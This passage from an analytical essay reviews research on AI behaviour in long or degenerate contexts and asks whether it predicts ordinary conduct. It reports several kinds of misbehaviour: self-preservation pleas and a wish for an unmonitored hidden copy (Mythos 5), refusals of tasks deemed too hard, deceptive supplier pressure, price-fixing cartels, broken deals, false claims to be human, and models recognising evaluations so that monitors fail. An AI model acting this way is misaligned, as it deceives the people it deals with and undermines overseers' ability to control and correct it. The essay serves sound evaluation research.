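Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and they worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, which makes the second explanation plausible but does not rule out the first.

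Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of degenerate context. Duan and colleagues found that some reasoning models looped more than chat models because they kept reconsidering problems they could not solve. A conversation without a task has no correct answer for a reasoning model to work towards, unlike a running sum, where the next step is clear.

The experiment didn't vary authorship, so it can't show whether machine authorship causes the change. Every history attributed the answers to the model, although the researchers had planted the wrong ones. To test whether attribution matters, they could put the same wrong totals in the user's turns. If accuracy then fell less, the effect would depend on who the text is attributed to as well as on what it says.

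### Whether models can tell who is writing

The style of machine writing would probably matter little if models could not distinguish it from human writing. Anthropic tested whether they can, using transcripts from Claude Code. One copy of a model imitated each user message, working from a summary of the message and a description of the user. Another copy then had to decide which of two transcripts contained the real user.

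More capable Claude models were better at imitating users and at detecting imitations, and detection was improving faster. Claude Mythos Preview imitated users relatively convincingly, with natural typos, long file paths, unexplained commands and shorter messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 often took these features as signs of AI writing.

A capable model can therefore use cues about authorship, at least when asked to compare two transcripts. In an ordinary conversation, it may not look for those cues, or may not behave differently when it finds them. Researchers could test this by giving a model either the real or the imitated user messages, keeping the rest of the transcript unchanged, and comparing its later behaviour. Anthropic's pairs of transcripts would suit this test well.

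Machine authorship could make repetition worse even if the model does not identify the author, because probable sentences reinforce themselves most and a model's own writing tends to be probable.

### A user who only says "hi"

When a user only repeats a greeting, the user's turns add almost no content to the context, but the model's replies are unrestricted. In one-off tests described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then replied "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the greetings as a meditative ritual, Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

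In the more systematic tests of Mythos Preview, the model continued its serial stories for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to emoji or a bare "hi". In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The model often urged the user to say "hi" again or tried to get them to send a different message, and its stories frequently touched on loneliness.

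The model's replies became more elaborate for dozens of turns. If it were simply copying the most repetitive text in its context, it should have started answering "hi" much sooner. The conversation still ended in emoji, so this can happen without a second model. The cause of the collapse is unclear because by then the context was long, full of the model's own writing, and extremely repetitive on the user's side.

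The 100-round dialogues studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues are a rough comparison. They had about as many rounds, but the user kept asking new questions, and the models kept answering. This suggests that a lack of new material contributes to collapse, though the studies used different models. Sending Mythos Preview 100 different but equally trivial messages would be a closer control. Researchers could also send 100 greetings while deleting the model's earlier replies, to test whether it runs out of things to write only when its own stories are in the context.

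### Shuffled and irrelevant text

Repeated greetings are monotonous but coherent. Tests of disordered contexts are much rarer, and no published study appears to fill a context with shuffled prose and then measure the assistant's character.

The filler used by Ding and colleagues may come close. GPT-4o scored 2.95 out of 3 after it and Cohere's Command A scored 2.82, so the filler left both models' assistant manner almost intact. If the filler was nonsense, these scores support the suggestion by Berczi and colleagues that a context has to point towards another character to change the model's own. But *ContextEcho* describes the filler as neutral prose in one place and as meaningless placeholder text in the style of Lorem ipsum in others.

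Hong and colleagues did use shuffled text, but to test whether models could find a relevant passage in a long document. Models often did better when the surrounding text was shuffled than when it was coherent. Disorder therefore does not harm every ability, and irrelevant text may be easier to ignore when it makes no sense. These results are weak evidence of what a model does when its context contains nothing but disordered text to respond to.

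Irrelevant text has been tested more directly, but the results are hard to trust. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added relevant or irrelevant passages over 15 rounds and asked six small models factual questions. They report that false answers increased, more so with irrelevant passages, and then levelled off after five to seven rounds. But their detector already flagged about 80% to 90% of answers as false near the start. From round 7 onwards, several models also had the same similarity scores to four decimal places, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Different models' answers should not match the references to exactly the same degree, so the score may have been measuring the added passages instead of the answers.

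### What reading and debate do to stated beliefs

Even orderly, human-written context can change the positions a model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, had them read or talk, then asked again. By "beliefs" they mean only these stated positions, not what a model might represent internally.

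For the reading test, the models read political and historical works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text. When the models researched the topics themselves, which usually left only excerpts and summaries in the context, their positions changed less, and GPT-5 changed its position on 1.7% of questions.

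Length contributed to the effect. The study compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of the same works. Longer reading generally led to larger shifts with conservative works, but with progressive works a shift tended to appear early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to shift.

The researchers also masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. This had no consistent effect on the shifts, so they suspect that a work's overall framing matters more than its specific claims. The model may be inferring a general outlook from what it reads, as Llama inferred a character from a few biographical facts. But an 80,000-word political book still contains many clues to its outlook after 200 sentences are masked.

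Conversation produced larger changes. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially harmful requests, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases. This rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in 24.9% of cases after debate and 27.2% after persuasion. Most changes in stated position came early in the conversation, while models' choices in practical tasks continued to change over more rounds.

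These figures probably overstate how often a model would change its answer to a random question, because the two models initially disagreed on the safety questions. The debates also can't show that machine-written text is more persuasive than human text, because they used different questions from the reading test and the other side was arguing for a position. The works in the reading test all leaned one way politically. A neutral book of equal length would show how many answers change for reasons other than that slant.

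AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, adds that more capable models often shift more because they absorb more of the context. GPT-5 fits this pattern in debate but not in research, where it shifted least of the six models. How much a model shifts seems to depend on the kind of context as well as on the model's ability.

### What the controls support so far

Length is the best-supported cause of some changes. It makes models less reliable and is probably one reason an assigned character fades, though large models can handle a long, correct history well. Length alone explains collapse poorly, because models stayed coherent through 100 rounds of varied questions and many drifted within a few turns of a real session.

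There is strong evidence that repetition, one kind of disorder, is a cause, since adding copies of a sentence directly raises the probability of another copy. Disorder in the sense of incoherence without repetition is almost untested in the relevant contexts. No experiment has isolated the effect of machine authorship by comparing human and machine text with the same content, length and place in the conversation.

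The most useful next experiment would start from a conversation between two copies of a model, just before it collapses. Researchers could have people rewrite one side's messages in their own words, keeping the meaning and length, and then let the models continue. If the conversation still collapsed at about the same point, machine style would be an unlikely cause. Replacing the same messages with new questions could then test whether the models had run out of material.

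## Whether behaviour in such contexts shows what a model is like elsewhere

Even a full explanation of why two copies of a model end up exchanging emoji would not show whether this behaviour helps predict how the model handles an ordinary request. The cause might operate only after dozens of turns without a task, or it might affect every reply too weakly for anyone to notice.

### Masks and mimics

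A fragile glass tends to break when struck. If someone packs it in foam, it survives the blow but is still fragile. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's disposition to break. An object can also seem fragile when it isn't. A steel cup wired to a small explosive flies apart when tapped, so the wiring mimics fragility.

If degenerate contexts reveal a model's character, then ordinary use hides it. A model may lean towards talking about consciousness, for example, while its users keep asking about something else. If these contexts distort the model's character, they produce striking behaviour that has little to do with what the model does elsewhere.

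Dispositions also depend on conditions, as when a glass breaks under a hammer but not under a feather. A model that drifts into bliss after 30 turns without a user is trivially disposed to do so in those conditions. People disagree about what this shows about its behaviour in other conditions, and they often conflate three claims. Let $P_M(B\mid D)$ be the probability that model $M$ shows behaviour $B$ in a degenerate context $D$.

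The behaviour is reproducible if its probability in a degenerate context, $P_M(B\mid D)$, stays about the same when researchers repeat the test or reword the prompt. It is specific to the model if other models have clearly different probabilities. It is predictive if models with a high $P_M(B\mid D)$ also tend to have a high $P_M(B'\mid O)$, where $O$ is ordinary use and $B'$ is a related behaviour, such as bringing up consciousness unprompted. A behaviour can be reproducible and specific to a model without being predictive, but only a predictive behaviour is evidence of the model's character in general.

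Getting the same result repeatedly in one context does not show that a model will behave the same way in another. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs. Yet after nine exchanges of neutral conversation, the scores had risen in four of five models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that what looks like a measurement of personality may be "prompt archaeology", which uncovers only the responses that the prompt's wording happens to trigger.

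### Letting go of the wheel

A conversation between two copies of a model, with no task and no user, looks like a way to test the model's own tendencies. Nobody else is directing the conversation, so its direction should come from the model. This seems similar to how a mechanic checks whether a car pulls to one side by briefly letting go of the steering wheel on a flat, straight road. A car that pulls left there also pulls left in traffic, where the driver corrects it without noticing.

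However, the result depends on the set-up. The seed prompt, the chat format and the demand for another message after a natural ending could all push different models towards similar behaviour. Models end differently under the same set-up, so the set-up can't explain everything. But differences between models in these unusual contexts needn't matter in ordinary ones.

Behaviour in degenerate contexts may be a poor guide to what a model is like elsewhere, because post-training hardly covers these contexts and so developers never selected what a model does in them. Training a model to be warm towards users presumably affects what it writes after forty nearly empty messages, but the effect may be an accident of how the training generalised. A slightly different training run might have produced a model that responds differently to those messages but is the same assistant in everyday use. Similarly,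 people can hallucinate after a long time in a dark, silent tank, and few of us would use the hallucinations to predict how they behave at work.

*CAPE* (2025) shows that a repetitive history can hide a model's usual answers. The models took a 120-item personality test and chose option (c) only two or three times. The researchers then falsified the record so that each model appeared to have answered (c) to every earlier item. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then chose (c) about 30 to 35 times, so much of their usual pattern survived. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These models are old, but the difference between them makes it harder to compare models' characters in repetitive contexts, because such a context may mask one model's character far more than another's.

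Anthropic has expressed doubt about whether self-play shows models' personalities or only their trained style. That doubt matters here because a habit of using ocean-wave emoji could be unique to one model and still have no bearing on how it treats people.

### Comparing self-play with preferences

If models steer free conversations towards what they like, the subjects of those conversations should match the preferences they show elsewhere. Anthropic measured those preferences with the same kind of paired choice it had given Claude Opus 4, using 3,600 tasks, and ranked the tasks by Elo rating.

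| Model | Most common subject in self-play | Among its highest-rated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself | ethical dilemmas, debugging, mathematical proofs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the performative side of the exchange | urgent practical help, invented worlds, expert explanations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its own experience | ethical dilemmas, introspection, invented worlds and languages |

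Only Mythos Preview shows a clear match. One of its highest-rated tasks was to describe, in the first person, its closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of the tongue, a topic two copies could easily have discussed. Haiku 4.5 liked debugging and proofs, but two copies with complete freedom mostly discussed their own conversation, though they could have set each other proofs.

The endings of these conversations match the models' preferences less well than the subjects do. All the models tested tended to prefer difficult tasks to trivial ones, Mythos Preview most strongly, but exchanging goodbyes or thumbs-up emoji is a very trivial task. The preferences were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between most rewordings of the question for Mythos Preview. The mismatch therefore supports the comparison with eating crisps out of habit, at least for the last part of these conversations.

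One could object that choosing between two tasks is very different from inventing one, since a model may prefer a task when offered it but not think of it unprompted. Anthropic could test this by giving the copies a list of their highest-rated tasks at the start of self-play. If they chose one and stayed with it, their usual endings would come more from failing to find something to do than from preferring to do nothing.

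### Habits that also appear with users

The best evidence that such behaviour carries over to other contexts is Mythos Preview's tendency to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, even on subjects that seem to engage it. Anthropic linked this to the model's trouble with ending conversations in self-play. When one user pointed out the habit, the model broke off mid-sentence and later confirmed that it had done so on purpose. These observations are employees' impressions, which Anthropic presents as illustrations, not formal evidence.

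The amplification of emotion may be another case. When Anthropic simulated users who kept criticising the model for a mistake, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became increasingly distressed over several turns. They also tended to take on the mood of a distressed user. Later models mostly did neither. Opus 4 and 4.1 are also the models known for escalating into bliss when talking to a copy of themselves, and such conversations stopped ending that way at about the same point in the series.

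Both changes may have had a common cause. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic made its written constitution for Claude a large part of training and improved its character training. But this is a single change between generations, so it counts as roughly one observation, however many models came before or after it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 still collapsed into emoji, so being less prone to amplify emotion did not prevent collapse.

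Themes such as loneliness are harder to find in ordinary use. Mythos Preview's stories about repeated greetings featured loneliness, but its apparent mood in deployment was mostly neutral or positive. It was negative in 1% to 2% of cases, nearly always because the model was failing at a task. Anthropic also described the mood of the newer Claude Opus 5 as neutral to mildly positive in training, deployment and audits.

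Ordinary use could still mask the theme, because someone asking for a bug fix gives a model little occasion to write about loneliness. Several employees also reported that Mythos Preview had declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, and the monitor for emotional tone flagged none of these cases.

A model can also adopt a striking voice without changing its conduct. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with Personascope, which measures how fully a model adopts a character separately from how harmful its answers become. They used a short seed to bring out "Spiral", a mystical character known from GPT-4o. Spiral scored 0.81 out of 1 for adoption but refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on one set of alignment questions. GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort scored as low as 28. A page of mystical text therefore doesn't imply that the model has become dangerous,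 though the researchers used small samples and mainly looked for harm, so they could have missed other changes.

### Agents left to run a business

Long runs by unattended agents resemble self-play because the context fills with the model's own actions and notes. They are closer to ordinary use, though, because the agent has a job and keeps receiving new information. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens and any notes it looked up.

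Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. But in its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report this to the FBI. According to The Decoder, it announced that "The business is dead" and that only law enforcement could now deal with the case. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly accused a supplier of cheating it and threatened a "TOTAL QUANTUM NUCLEAR LEGAL INTERVENTION".

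Every model had runs that derailed, and few recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context became full, which is further evidence that a long context is not enough to cause them. In the excerpts, the model first formed a false belief about its situation and then built on its own alarmed messages. The FBI run is a very poor guide to how Sonnet usually ran the business, though Sonnet's average results would not have led anyone to expect that run.

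Similar trouble occurred outside simulations. When Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Newer models do much better. Early testers of Mythos Preview could leave it to work on coding tasks unattended for many hours, which they could not do with earlier models. *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI describes it as covering a full simulated year and many millions of tokens.

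Most of the problems testers now report are misconduct that requires coherent planning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model inventing a cheaper competing offer to pressure a supplier. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, though the gap could be due to chance. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then soon sold below it.

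This behaviour is probably a better guide than an exchange of emoji to how a model would act in a real business, because the situation is much more similar. It doesn't show that meltdowns have disappeared, because a good average can hide one, as it did in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results.

### Unrelated text before a question

A test's result can change without an extreme context. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether it supported being unplugged, and the answer was yes. The answer to the same question was no after the model had written a first-person poem about fear and an uncertain path.

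One study tested five models of the GPT-3 family on nine traits and opinions, in about 32,000 short dialogues. Each question followed one of 16 harmless exchanges containing a poem, a story, a satire or an opinion piece. Many of these exchanges barely changed the average answer, though individual answers could move in both directions. In one version of the model, stories reduced agreement with the view that duties matter more than consequences, while in a later version all four kinds of text increased it. Answers about conscientiousness depended less on the preceding text in versions with more fine-tuning, as one would expect if training makes a trait stable across the situations that the training covers.

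Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a more recent test of the same kind. They took short pleasant, neutral and unpleasant texts, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral choices. For each pair of actions, they measured

$$\text{MMAP}=\frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f)+p(a_v)}$$

where $a_f$ follows a common moral rule and $a_v$ breaks it. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B.

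The mood of the text explains only part of that drop. In every model, unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most about 10 points more than neutral ones did. In Llama, even pleasant texts lowered it, and most of the effect came from having any unrelated text before the question. GPT-4.1 shifted much less, and several of its shifts were not statistically significant. The three open models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current frontier models.

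Psychologists have long had a similar argument about people. Situationists hold that circumstances such as a pleasant smell or the noise of a lawnmower explain behaviour better than stable traits do. Some critics dispute the experiments, and others reply that a trait can include sensitivity to situations. This last reply applies to models too. "Honest" might mean honest when asked directly in an ordinary chat, in which case a test in another context measures something else.

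### What one disturbing transcript shows

A disturbing transcript shows that a model can behave that way in at least one context. Judging how often it does so requires knowing how many transcripts the tester looked through. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about 2,300 automated audits per model. In that many audits, a behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand chance per audit has about a 90% chance of turning up at least once ($1-0.999^{2300}$).

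The tester should therefore report the number of attempts, rerun the last few turns many times and try the same request in an ordinary context. If the behaviour disappears there, it may still matter for safety, since attackers can recreate unusual contexts and drift makes harmful answers more likely. It would then be evidence of a risk under certain conditions rather than of the model's general character.

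Calm behaviour in a short test is weak evidence that a model will stay calm in a longer run. A slide in Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* listed 2,000 turns for *Vending-Bench 2* and at most 175 for the other benchmarks shown. A model with a constant 0.01% chance of derailing at each turn would derail in 1.7% of 175-turn tests but in 18% of 2,000-turn runs. If the risk began only at turn 300, no number of 175-turn tests would reveal it.

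Short tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character were at first more likely than usual to answer harmful requests, but moved towards their normal rate over a long dialogue. The models also refused more harmless requests as the dialogue went on, a fault that a short test would largely miss.

The result also depends on whether the tester measures what a model says or what it does. Geng and colleagues compared models' stated positions with the choices they made when using tools. After reading political texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated positions but 25.6% of its choices. GPT-5 barely changed its positions after doing its own research, but it changed 9.9% of its choices. A tester who interviews a model after a long session could therefore find its views almost unchanged even though its actions have shifted.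 *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) recommends checking an agent's behaviour during a task as well as its final answer, because persuasive text unrelated to the task can affect what the agent does.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can also fail to carry over from one context to another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an internal direction that separated true answers from false ones in an empty context. After the model was told that it was "opposite day" and saw a few examples, the positions of true and false answers along that direction reversed. A monitor built in short, clean contexts could therefore raise false alarms or miss real problems in a long or strange one. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished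 evaluations from real use, though the effect on its behaviour was modest.

### Which opinions count as the model's own

The same uncertainty applies to claims about whether a model is content. Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5's view of its situation was mildly positive, averaging 4.51 out of 7 across a large set of interviews. Its responses were very different in three conversations framed as therapy. One included a request for Anthropic to thank it by name, another a wish for a hidden copy of itself to run without oversight, and a third the plea "Don't stop running me".

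Anthropic then added its usual interview questions to the end of those three conversations, and the answers were more negative than in the ordinary interviews. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that its welfare claims assume opinions from interviews carry over to deployed copies. It thinks they mostly do, because this kind of drift was rare in its audits, but it has no measure of how far they carry over and no clear view of which opinions are "valid".

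The interviews aren't a neutral baseline either, because Mythos 5's internal representations of emotion became more positive when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's welfare team. Self-reports can also stay steady while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing strongly marked characters rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, while observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed the character fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt.

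Ordinary contexts should carry the most weight in judging what most deployed copies of a model would say, because they are the most common. A single therapy transcript is weak evidence about most copies. If models can suffer, though, a copy in a rare and miserable conversation would matter too, and even a thousand calm interviews would be weak evidence about that copy.

### Predicting the ending in advance

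Most of these comparisons are made after the endings are known, when it is easy to find some match. A better test would be to measure each model's tendencies in ordinary use and predict how its long conversation will end before running it.

Researchers would first fix a list of themes, such as consciousness, system design and farewells. They would then give each model about 1,000 short conversations on neutral subjects, such as recipes or spreadsheets, and count how often it raises each theme unasked. Let $\ell_{M,k}$ be model $M$'s rate for theme $k$ minus the average rate across models, in percentage points. For open models, they could also steer the model away from its assistant character on everyday prompts and record the same measure, $s_{M,k}$. Finally, they would run long self-play conversations and fit

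$$P(k\mid M)=\frac{e^{\alpha_k+\beta\ell_{M,k}+\gamma s_{M,k}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j+\beta\ell_{M,j}+\gamma s_{M,j}}}$$

where $P(k\mid M)$ is the probability that the conversation ends on theme $k$. The number $\alpha_k$ is the pull of a theme whichever model is talking, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights of the two measurements.

Suppose there are only two themes, consciousness and system design, with equal pull, and that $\gamma$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model whose lean towards consciousness is 2 points greater than its lean towards system design should end on consciousness with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

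The researchers would then fix these numbers and predict the ending for each model they had not used. The predictions would have to be right more often than always guessing the most common ending. With five equally common endings and ten new models, random guessing would get six or more right less than 1% of the time. The models should come from several developers, since successive models from one company resemble each other too much to count as separate tests.

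If $\ell$ predicted the endings well, that would favour amplification and show that endings reflect something present in ordinary use. If $s$ predicted the endings and $\ell$ did not, that would support the view that the context brings out another character. If only the $\alpha_k$ mattered, some themes would dominate in any dialogue, and the ending would carry no information about the particular model.

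If models are instead copying, whatever theme appears in the first few messages should persist, and once those messages are known, knowing which model is involved should not help predict later themes. The researchers could test this by adding early mentions of each theme to the equation. *DelusionEval* (2026) varies how many earlier messages a chatbot sees and, in a separate analysis, controls for how often the same behaviour already occurred in the chatbot's previous turns. The same control would help separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a theme repeating itself.

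If none of these measurements predicted the endings of new models, the distortion view would be the most plausible. On that view, each ending is largely an accident of how training generalised.

Even a clear success for $\ell$ would only connect a model's endings to its favourite subjects and habits. Researchers could test whether the endings reflect the model's character more broadly by checking whether they also predict honesty or refusals in ordinary use, and whether they do so better than a short test of the same trait.
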